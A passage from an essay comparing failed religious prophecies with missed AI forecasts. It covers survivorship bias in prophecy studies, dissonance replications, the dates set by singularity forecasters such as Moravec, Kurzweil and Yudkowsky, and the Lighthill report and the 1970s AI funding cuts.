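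Melton thinks groups usually end up with an answer like Edson's. He starts from three responses that Zygmunt listed: admitting a mistake about the date, blaming some force for interfering, and claiming the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton argues that in the long run, believers tend to move the event to a spiritual plane where nobody can check it. A network called the Universal Link expected a revelation by Christmas 1967 "through the medium of nuclear evolution", which members understood as something everyone would see. A year later, one member described an outpouring of cosmic energy that had been going on ever since.

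He also argued that outsiders exaggerate how much depends on a single prediction. Members can draw on friendships in the group, shared rituals and a system of belief to repair the damage after a failed prediction. He concluded that such tests "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups", but he rejected the claim about recruiting. Forty years before Kelly, he pointed out that Martin's group had sought press attention before the flood was due.

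The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the research again in 1999. He called the results mixed but thought many groups do survive, for reasons "much more complicated" than the 1956 book implies (quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*).

Kelly (2025) disputes even this. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because scholars can more easily find groups that lasted. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 groups set a date and 70 of them break up within a year of it. Twenty years later, a scholar finds 24 of the 30 survivors but only 7 of the 70 that broke up. She would conclude that 77% of groups survive, although the true figure is 30%.

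Religions seem to leave better records of their beginnings than of their ends, as Stausberg, Wright and Cusack (2020) observe in *The Demise of Religion*. They also describe how a quiet group can be mistaken for an extinct one. Writers declared the Muggletonians, an English sect founded in 1652, extinct in the late nineteenth century, but the last known member died in 1979.

Kelly finds that even among the published cases, groups most often collapsed. He rechecked the five that Melton had cited as survivors. Two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many of its members, and he could not establish what happened to another. Dawson had listed a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it was defunct. The two groups that researchers joined before the predicted date, Martin's and the Baha'i sect, could not have been chosen for having survived. One dissolved and the other shrank.

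Two cases are very few, and Kelly counts groups. A count of people might give a different answer, since a single movement like the Millerites could outnumber hundreds of groups the size of Martin's. He also finds that groups do better if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations. The Millerites fit this pattern because Miller admitted his error, but his followers could go back to the same texts without him.

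### Dissonance in the laboratory

Apart from the study of Martin's group, psychologists have tested Festinger's theory mostly in experiments, often by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. A student who freely agrees to argue for higher tuition fees should feel some discomfort, which she can reduce by deciding that higher fees aren't so bad. If she is simply following instructions, she can blame the experimenter, so her opinion should change less.

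Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each condition and found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

| What the students wrote | Average support for the unpopular policy |
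|---|---|
| An essay in favor, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 |
| An essay in favor, on instruction | 2.66 |
| An essay on other policies, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.14 |

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions (the gap of −0.03 standard deviations is indistinguishable from zero). Arguing for the policy made students somewhat more favorable to it than writing about something else did, by 0.26 standard deviations. Dissonance could explain this, but so could the simpler idea that people partly persuade themselves when they think up arguments. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. However, among those who had heard the reminder, the most conflicted tended to be the least favorable to the policy, although the theory suggests they had the most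 discomfort to reduce.

Critics replied that even the instructed students had felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that instructed participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and that researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory. They ask whether anyone would have complained about the pandemic or the length of the essays if the experiment had worked. The same question is worth asking about forecasters' excuses for missed dates. Sleegers and colleagues also say they have not disproved the theory, since they tested only one type of experiment.

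Writing an essay about tuition is very different from waiting for a flying saucer, so the result provides little direct evidence about failed prophecies. But it removes a common reason for trusting the 1956 book, the belief that the laboratory evidence for its mechanism was so solid that the details of one case hardly mattered.

### The claim that AGI belief is millenarian

A millenarian movement expects a sudden and complete transformation of the world, usually soon. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci applied the idea to AI in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). The book is mainly about the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into machines. Geraci found that their popular books share four features with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated in it, expect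 a new world that will end the division, and promise its inhabitants purified bodies. In the AI version, the biological body holds people back, and the new bodies are robotic or virtual. Geraci wanted to understand what such stories do for the people who tell them, including the prestige and funding they can bring to a field. He did not present the similarities as proof that the predictions were false.

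Kurzweil had already answered this kind of comparison in 2005. He wrote that his view was a matter of understanding rather than faith, and that he had reached it by studying trends in technology, not by looking for a substitute for religion. His reply is partly reasonable, because anyone can check a trend in computing power, but nobody can tell from that trend when people will be able to copy their minds. In 2008, the sociologist James Hughes accepted that millenarian thinking can make people fatalistic or too hopeful about technological dangers, but he did not think this made the dangers unreal.

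Geraci's description suits a prediction that people will live forever as software, but it hardly suits the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, which concerns the quality and cost of office work. His four features also don't include a date. Even if belief in AGI is millenarian in content, it doesn't follow that believers will respond to a missed date as the people in *When Prophecy Fails* supposedly did. Showing that they will requires a separate argument, which has to overcome six differences between the two cases.

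### Six differences

Martin said her prophecy would come true on 21 December and gave no probability, so she was proved wrong when nothing happened that day. Many AI forecasters, such as the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, give probabilities, so one missed date may be only weak evidence against their forecasts. Elon Musk's 2019 prediction was more like Martin's, because he said he was certain that Tesla would meet that year's deadline for its software.

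**Evidence before the date.** In October 1954 nobody could check whether the flood was on schedule. AI forecasters can track test scores, revenue and the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, and they often revise their dates long before those dates arrive. But Martin's followers also thought they were seeing early evidence in the strangers who kept turning up at the door, several of whom were researchers sent to study the prophecy. An AI forecaster makes a similar mistake if she counts new investment as independent support for her date when the investors invested because they had read forecasts like hers.

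AI predictions can come partly true in visible ways. A sceptic can ride in one of Waymo's driverless cars, whereas no part of the predicted flood arrived. When Edson and the Universal Link claimed that their prophecies had been fulfilled, they had to say the event had happened where outsiders couldn't see it. Visible progress makes AI forecasters' claims easier to check, but it also makes it more tempting to redefine the prediction, as happened with Dario Amodei's prediction about code.

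None of these studies describes a group whose prophecy failed because the event came early. AI forecasts regularly fail that way, as the survey forecasts of AI companies' revenue for 2025 did. If people defend beliefs they have publicly committed to, a sceptic who said "not in my lifetime" should be as likely to do so as an enthusiast who said "by 2025". A critic who applies the comparison only to enthusiasts has assumed that the enthusiasts are the ones who are wrong.

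Martin's followers made personal sacrifices for their belief. Laughead lost his job, and others gave Martin money to leave the area. AI companies get money from investors and customers, many of whom need not believe in any predicted date. As with the self-driving companies, funding can decide which AI companies survive, so a company's survival is poor evidence of its staff's faith. Money also gives executives a reason to announce early dates they don't fully believe, and dissonance theory doesn't apply to a forecaster who was never convinced.

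AI forecasters have no single leader like Martin, whose group depended on what she wrote next and was still waiting for a sign at Christmas. Some forecasters, such as Ryan Greenblatt, openly dispute the companies' dates, though smaller circles can still rely heavily on a few people. A shared method also has the advantage that Kelly sees in scripture, because anyone can use it to recalculate the date after a prominent forecaster has given up. This makes forecasts easier to correct, but people can also keep using a bad method after many failed dates.

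### What is left of the comparison

There is very little evidence that a missed date strengthens belief and increases recruiting, even in religious groups. A critic who expects AI forecasters to respond this way is relying on a single case that did not happen as *When Prophecy Fails* described.

Some AI forecasters change the date, blame interference, or claim that the prediction has partly come true, which are the three responses Zygmunt lists. But the political experts Tetlock studied did much the same without belonging to any religious movement. They are the better comparison because they also gave probabilities and had evidence to follow, and Tetlock measured how much their beliefs changed.

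Martin's case still shows that someone can give up a prediction without losing trust in its source. She abandoned the flood prediction within months, which on its own looks like a healthy response to evidence, but she went on trusting the messages it came from. An AI forecaster can likewise move her date by three years without changing her method. Anyone judging her response can ask how much confidence in the method she has lost.

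Festinger's idea about commitment also remains plausible. Someone who has left a career, founded a company or put off having children because of an AI forecast has more to lose by doubting it than someone who answered a survey. Neither Kelly's archival work nor the essay experiment shows that such sacrifices have no effect. But nobody has properly tested the idea on AI forecasters, and a critic can't assume it's true to dismiss a particular person's reasons.

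The lesson about survivorship applies to AI more directly. Anyone who studied only the forums and companies still making forecasts would conclude that AI believers never give up. Many researchers who stopped discussing human-level AI after about 1973 may have given up on it, but they left few explanations. The singularity enthusiasts of the 1990s are easier to study because they kept writing.

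## Following a community through its own dates: transhumanists and the singularity

The singularity enthusiasts of the 1990s named many dates, and much of what they wrote before those dates survives. They belonged to transhumanism, a wider movement whose members want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many of them argued on the Extropians mailing list, so its archives show both what they expected at the time and what they later remembered expecting.

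### Moravec and the price of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does, then asked when someone could afford a machine that did as much. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his answer changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | What had to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | An effort on the scale of the Apollo program | About 1984 |
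| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | As much effort as the weapons laboratories received | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer becomes this powerful | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer becomes this powerful | About 2030 |

Between the first and third rows, Moravec's date moved about forty years later in roughly eleven years, a slope of almost four. Most of that shift came from a failed condition. Once he stopped expecting a huge AI project, he recalculated for ordinary computers that were getting cheaper, which is a sensible way to revise a forecast. His recollection may simplify what happened a little, though. In the introduction to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that the gap in computing power could close in ten years and that machines might match humans "perhaps by the next decade", but he did not mention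 Apollo.

In the last revision, Moravec called for ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, but his date hardly moved because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he expected.

These dates are for hardware, and they apply to intelligence only if software keeps up. Moravec thought it would, and one of his shorter-term predictions tests this. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computer power to increase a thousandfold within a decade, making it possible to build robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. By 2004 his company was building vehicles that ran about a billion operations per second, roughly a thousand times what robots had in 1990, but he compared their brainpower to a guppy's. The hardware had arrived a few years late and matched a simpler animal than he had predicted, partly because he had raised his estimate of how much computing a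 brain does.

Critics have also given Moravec an earlier date than he chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec who projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough by 2010, but he expected machines to equal humans in forty years, or about 2028.

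### Vinge's window

The thirty years that Vernor Vinge gave in 1993 ended in March 2023. He added the window of 2005 to 2030 to make the claim precise, so 2030 is the fairer deadline.

Vinge never changed his range. In a 2003 note reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he called it still reasonable. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he reported that friends asked him, "are we on schedule?" He answered that they were. Both judgments were reasonable, because most of the range still lay ahead.

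Vinge had also said that if the singularity were not coming, he would expect hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s and large software projects to keep failing as they grew. Few forecasters in this movement said in advance what evidence would count against their predictions. By 2010 he thought hardware was still on Moravec's curve, since the fastest supercomputers had passed a thousand trillion operations per second. When journalists compared the singularity to a religious apocalypse, he replied that one of his scenarios, in which networked intelligence fills everyday objects, was closer to animism.

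### Yudkowsky's target dates

Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, but he began by trying to build it as fast as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to create a program that could improve itself until it surpassed humans. His target was 2010, preferably 2005. He feared that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would soon produce weapons able to wipe out humanity, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. He wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline for achieving this, "not the most likely date". He announced the plan on the mailing list on 1 January 2000, and there he added the condition "Assuming we get started soon".

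Missing a target is a failure at a project rather than a bad forecast, but Yudkowsky also made forecasts. In January 2001 a list member, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky's date had gone from 2035 to 2025 to 2008, and asked why. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that his range still extended to 2020 and that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", but this forecast failed.

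Yudkowsky gave several reasons for the earlier date. He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by a factor of a thousand or more, and he thought nanotechnology and other fields were moving faster than expected. He had also stopped asking how late the singularity might come and started asking how soon he would have to act. This last change turns a forecast into a planning deadline, so it should not have moved the expected date. The first reason is weak because, unlike Moravec's chart of computer prices, Yudkowsky's confidence in his own design could not be checked until he built it.

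The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in July 2000, gave similar dates. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes its guess that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel also quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

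### Repudiation and missing pages

Yudkowsky later disowned his early work more completely than anyone else whose predicted dates appear here. On his website, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share.

Garfinkel argues that this leaves out the forecasting mistakes. In his reading, Yudkowsky's accounts of his youth explain why he took so long to worry about AI with the wrong goals, but not why he expected nanotechnology and AI so soon. Defenders answer that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens, and that he doesn't need to list his errors because he rejects everything he wrote then. His age is a good reason not to hold the dates against him personally, but it doesn't explain why he expected the technologies so soon. A blanket rejection also tells readers less about his later judgment than a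 list of errors would.

Yudkowsky came closer to an explanation in the 2021 essay, where he quotes his own 1999 estimate of 2020 for AI, with a nanotechnology war before 2015, and has an imaginary critic complain that it lacked a probability distribution. He calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and concedes only that his behavior seems to imply a median well before 2050. Yet he had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "not totally seriously" according to *Biological Anchors*. His reluctance to name dates avoids false precision, but it leaves critics little to grade while he goes on criticizing other people's dates.

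Many of the original pages have moved or disappeared, which may often be due to the ordinary decay of old websites. *The Plan to Singularity* survives on a mirror site, with a notice at the top that much of it is obsolete. Yudkowsky added the notice because he had come to think that a small private team could build the AI with fewer resources than the plan required. He was becoming more optimistic, but readers could easily mistake the notice for a retraction. His repudiation was public, but a reader who finds only the repudiation won't learn which dates he had given.

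### Goertzel's ten years

In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At a conference three years later he said he had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), which also reported the caveat that it would take ten years "if we really tried". He had kept his date of 2016 and stated a condition in advance, as the fusion planners did in 1976. But the fusion planners attached budgets to their dates, whereas nobody can say how much effort counts as really trying, so a missed date can always be blamed on too little effort.

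Felton (2024) reported in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* that by March 2024 Goertzel thought very capable AI might arrive by 2029, with the singularity soon after. His predicted date had moved thirteen years later in eighteen years, a slope of about 0.7, so the predicted wait had shrunk from ten years to five.

### Kurzweil's marks

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in about 2045, and he has kept both dates. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the second date as an extrapolation of how much computing power people will be able to buy, combined with a guess about how much would be needed to disrupt society. Only the extrapolation can be checked year by year.

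Kurzweil defends his method by pointing to his record. Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct and 78% were right to the year. Outside graders have judged his record much more harshly. When asked for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars.

| Grader | What was graded | Share counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
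| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Dan Luu | A list of predictions on Wikipedia | 7% |

The first count comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which lists 89 predictions Kurzweil called "entirely correct" and 13 he called "essentially correct". Kurzweil published the second, longer review in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Stuart Armstrong organized the three volunteer gradings and reported the two for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Slashdot summarized his results for 2019. Luu, a programmer who compared the records of several futurists, did the last grading himself.

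Much of the spread in scores comes from the grading rules. Kurzweil counted 12 of the 147 predictions as essentially correct although they were a year or two late, which raised his score from 78% to 86%. According to Armstrong's description of his method, his volunteers could call a statement true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. They marked 12% of the predictions for 2019 true and another 12% weakly true, so counting the weakly true ones doubles the score.

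How a grader divides up a prediction matters even more. Suppose each prediction makes three independent claims, and each claim has a 70% chance of being right. Three graders could agree on every fact and still report different accuracy rates. One who scores the claims separately will report 70%, one who requires all three to be right will report 34%, and one who requires at least one to be right will report 97%.

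Luu's 7% isn't directly comparable with Kurzweil's 86% because Luu graded the Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited as evidence of Kurzweil's accuracy, not the 147 predictions. The volunteers' results are the better check because they cover Kurzweil's own predictions for 2009 and several people graded them. The two groups of volunteers differed by twelve percentage points, but both scored him far below 86%. Kurzweil had a commercial reason to grade himself generously. IEEE Spectrum reports that Singularity University, which he co-founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, and that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision.

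Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead. He may have expected everything too soon. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade early, and in 2039, in case change came half as fast as he expected.

Not all of Kurzweil's dates stayed the same, either. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had changed the date to 2029. The date had moved eighteen years later in fifteen years, a slope of 1.2, so Kurzweil's reputation for constancy comes from predictions whose dates hadn't yet passed.

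### What held the community together

Unlike Dorothy Martin's followers, who all waited for the same night, the singularity enthusiasts had dates from 2005 to 2045 and several theories of how it would happen, so no single miss could embarrass them all. Vinge thought the variety of possible routes was one of the strongest arguments for expecting the singularity. That variety also meant that people could lose faith in one route and remain in the community because they still believed in another.

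Many members also saw the singularity as something to bring about. Yudkowsky told the list in June 1999 that a futurist sees possibilities and a "Singularitarian" sees goals. In a "hoped-for timeline" that October, he imagined the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, announcing in July 2007 that it was testing an AI. If such a date passes, a member can conclude that the work needs more money or better ideas, and carry on. This reasoning helps members avoid discouragement, but it also lets them keep the theory behind the project without considering whether the missed date counts against it.

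The larger change was in what members wanted. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that every year without superintelligence increased the risk that nanotechnology would destroy the world. Over the next few years he concluded that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would itself be the catastrophe, and the institute turned from hastening AI to making it safe. For people who accept that argument, each year without superintelligence gives them more time to prepare. They aren't disappointed when an early date passes, so they have little cognitive dissonance to resolve.

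The order of events suggests that they did not change the goal to escape the failed dates. Yudkowsky's rejection of his early views covers work up to 2001, before any of those dates (2005, 2008 and 2010) had arrived. He had changed his view of the danger, but he did not give up short timelines at the same time. Garfinkel cites a text from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky still seemed to think a very small team could create AGI.

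Goertzel came from the same early mailing lists but did not follow him. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* still presents Goertzel as an advocate of speeding up AGI. The community survived partly by splitting into groups that wanted opposite things but remained interested in the same event.

Unlike Martin's group, some members also began to study forecasting itself. By 2012 the Singularity Institute, whose own most likely dates had just passed, had collected the 257 AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed. They found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

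### The dates still open

Yudkowsky's range and Goertzel's first date have passed. The other main dates are still in the future as of December 2026, and they look much more plausible than they did ten years ago.

Vinge's window has four years left. The Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system, April 2030, falls just inside it, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI at 2050, if it comes at all. Vinge, who died in 2024, set a higher bar than either because he required intelligence greater than human. But he allowed it to come from computer networks or from people closely linked to computers. Someone could cite those routes to claim, on thin evidence, that his prediction had come true, since AI already helps people do things that neither could do alone.

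Hardware is close to meeting Moravec's date. Graphics processors that cost less than $1,000 can exceed 100 trillion operations per second if very simple arithmetic counts. No robot has the general abilities of a person, so adequate hardware now seems to have been the easier half of his forecast.

Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and this has arguably happened early, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025. Metaculus requires a much harder test, and a few years ago its average forecast for general AI was decades later than 2029. If a machine passes a demanding test by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for naming that date in 2005, when few others would. But that success would not make 24% accuracy on his predictions for 2019 a good record, or show that his curves were the reason he was right. It is too early to grade his prediction of a singularity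 in 2045.

### The people who left

This history covers only people who kept publishing or were prominent enough for others to preserve their writing, so the survivorship bias that distorts studies of failed prophecy affects it too. Someone who joined the Extropians list in 1999, expected the singularity by 2010 and lost interest in 2006 probably never wrote an essay about it. Such people could have been a small minority of the list's members or most of them.

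The archives could partly solve this problem. A researcher could list everyone who posted in January 2001, when Fehlinger asked about the changing dates, and find out what each of them believed ten and twenty years later. Choosing the sample before looking at the outcome would avoid treating the loyal members as representative of everyone. This method would still miss people who read the list but never posted.

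## Measuring lost credibility: the Lighthill report and the funding cuts of the 1970s

The singularity enthusiasts needed little money to keep going, but the AI researchers of the 1960s depended on governments, some of which stopped paying in the 1970s. People now call this the first *AI winter*, a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The usual explanation is that researchers had promised too much and their funders lost patience. Testing this explanation means checking whether outsiders withdrew their support and whether they did so because of the missed promises.

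### An outsider's verdict

In late 1971 Brian Flowers, who ran the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer, the PDP-10. Lighthill held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid dynamics, but he had never worked on AI. He charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). His survey is dated July 1972. The council published it the next year with four replies, so *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains arguments on both sides of the case.

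Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or translate languages. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", covered any program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job or explaining the brain, such as chess programs and a program that could converse about toy blocks. He thought A and C had made respectable but disappointing progress. B was supposed to connect them, and he thought it was failing so badly that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

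Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the *combinatorial explosion*. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. To look six steps ahead, it must check a million sequences, and to look twelve steps ahead, a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill thought programs could get around this only if people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements because its designers had built in a great deal of chemistry. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

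Lighthill also held researchers' forecasts against them. Scientists he called able and respected had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He admitted that it might be fairer to judge robot research by its achievements than by early hopes, but he compared it with those hopes anyway because some people were still making "wild predictions". The old misses counted for more because the field seemed not to have learned from them. He added that most researchers had expected less than was claimed in print, and that the failure of those claims embarrassed them.

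Lighthill's own forecasts were fairly accurate. He reported the view that nobody would build a general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and nobody did. He also expected AI to split within 25 years into specialties tied to their applications, as vision, speech and robotics roughly had by the 1990s. He was too pessimistic about handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach" of machines. By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also wrote that category B might lose prestige and then funding if it kept failing. This prediction could help bring about the loss of funding, because he was writing to the people who supplied it.

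### The replies

Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, attacked Lighthill's method. Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. He had also visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot. Michie thought the real link between automation and brain research was a general theory of intelligence. He saw robots as laboratory equipment for developing that theory, like the wind tunnels engineers build to test theories of airflow. Agar found it ironic that Michie had drawn a similar map of the field in an earlier review for the same council. Michie's map was a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his own map, directly or indirectly, from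 Michie's.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the failure of the "wilder forecasts" was irrelevant to the merit of the work. He was right about the science, since a failed forecast doesn't make a program any worse. But a funder is paying for future results, so how well applicants have predicted their results in the past should affect how much it pays. Sutherland also thought that much of British AI was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of £1 million at once.

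John McCarthy replied from the United States in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that Lighthill's scheme had no place for AI's main scientific aim, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether a person or a machine did it. He also wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But under the heading "Did We Deserve It?" he conceded part of the charge about forecasts. Inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with time scales, and he said the rest of the field would be relieved if they were more guarded. McCarthy himself had bet £250 on better computer chess by 1978, and he lost the bet that year when the chess master David Levy beat the best program available.

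In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose field was fluid dynamics, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Other researchers later made considerable progress on turbulence.

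### What Britain lost

The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among Britain's academic establishment, including the council, that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt to organize a major program came in September 1982. Popular histories often add that AI research survived at only three universities, Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Edinburgh and Sussex already had the two main groups before the report, so this is weaker evidence of a collapse than it sounds. These histories also seldom give the council's yearly spending on AI before and after 1973, which would be the most useful figure.

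The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* traces the department to a small group that Michie set up in a flat in 1963, and treats Lighthill's report as the end of its first period. Gregory and the theoretical psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins joined Michie, and in 1966 a large council grant to the three funded a new department. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, before the report was commissioned. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974, the year the university moved most of the remaining researchers into a new Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and gave Michie a separate research unit.

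Lighthill wrote in 1982 that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven Gregory and Longuet-Higgins away, and that the reorganization after his report had helped greatly. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, but Gregory's departure date supports him on the first point. Good work continued at Edinburgh. Within a few years researchers there could use the American machine they had wanted, and by 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a fast version of the programming language Prolog for it. AI researchers in many countries adopted this version.

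### Three American cuts

The United States had no single report like Lighthill's. Its cuts came at different times and for different reasons.

The first funding cut hit machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. By the mid-1960s the government had spent about $20 million on the problem. A 1966 report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) ended that support. The committee's chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait.

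Dostert's date had passed years earlier, but ALPAC's case against machine translation was mostly about cost. It found that human translators were faster, more accurate and about half the price of machine translation, and that the government had no shortage of them. At that price, machine translation would have failed the comparison even if it had arrived on schedule. The committee still recommended funding research on language and computers, and tools to help human translators. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who replied to Lighthill, thought machine translation had failed as a technology but had produced ideas that AI researchers later took as their own.

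The second cut arose from military funding rules, not forecasts. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. The rule applied to every science the department supported. Congress softened the wording a year later, but managers at ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), the department agency that funded the leading AI laboratories, increasingly wanted projects with military uses.

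In the third case, researchers met their resolution criterion on time but lost their funding because the criterion did not describe what the funder wanted. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year speech-understanding program, at about $3 million a year. Its written targets required a system to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, managed 1,011 words with an error rate of about 5%. DARPA still declined to fund a second five-year program. Harpy could handle only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar, and by some accounts DARPA had hoped for something a pilot could talk to.

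### Missed dates against the other causes

Some insiders blamed the promises. Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, recalled that researchers had promised DARPA too much, felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, and so promised more. McCarthy's review shows that he, a founder of the field, thought other people's predictions had embarrassed it. Lighthill also used the predictions in his argument.

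But Lighthill would probably have been hostile without them. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and Category B was by definition the part of AI that lacked those ties. Agar also found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer before he wrote his supposedly independent report. The council had other advice from its own panel of computer specialists, which in 1972 had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

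University politics also played a part. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, thought the field's publicity, concentration of talent and emphasis on research over teaching made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads. Money was also tight, and Lighthill wrote that scientists with military funding could close ranks and hide their disagreements, but that a poorer country such as Britain could not afford this.

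Comparing Britain and the United States makes missed dates look even less important. The most famous dated promises, including Simon's, came from Americans, so American AI should have suffered more if broken promises were the main cause of the cuts. Yet Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s, while in Britain one council's loss of confidence affected almost everyone in the field. The number of funders a field has may therefore matter more than the number of dates it has missed, as it did for the self-driving companies that relied on a single carmaker. The comparison is rough, because American AI was also much larger and scientifically stronger to begin with.

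The missed promises are best seen as a contributing cause of the funding cuts. They gave people who already doubted AI, or wanted its money for something else, an argument that its defenders found hard to answer. They mattered most in machine translation and in Britain, and least in the Mansfield Amendment.

### Four ways to measure the loss

Possible measures of a field's lost credibility are its funding, staff, publications and people's willingness to use its name, but each can also change for other reasons.

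| Measure | What would suggest lost credibility | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | AI's share of a funder's budget falls while similar fields keep theirs | A cut to all basic research |
| Staff | Researchers leave AI or cannot find posts in it | A quarrel in one department, or better jobs abroad |
| Publications and membership | AI shrinks relative to the rest of computing | Papers on work funded years earlier |
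| Name | People doing the same work stop calling it AI | A sincere change of aims |

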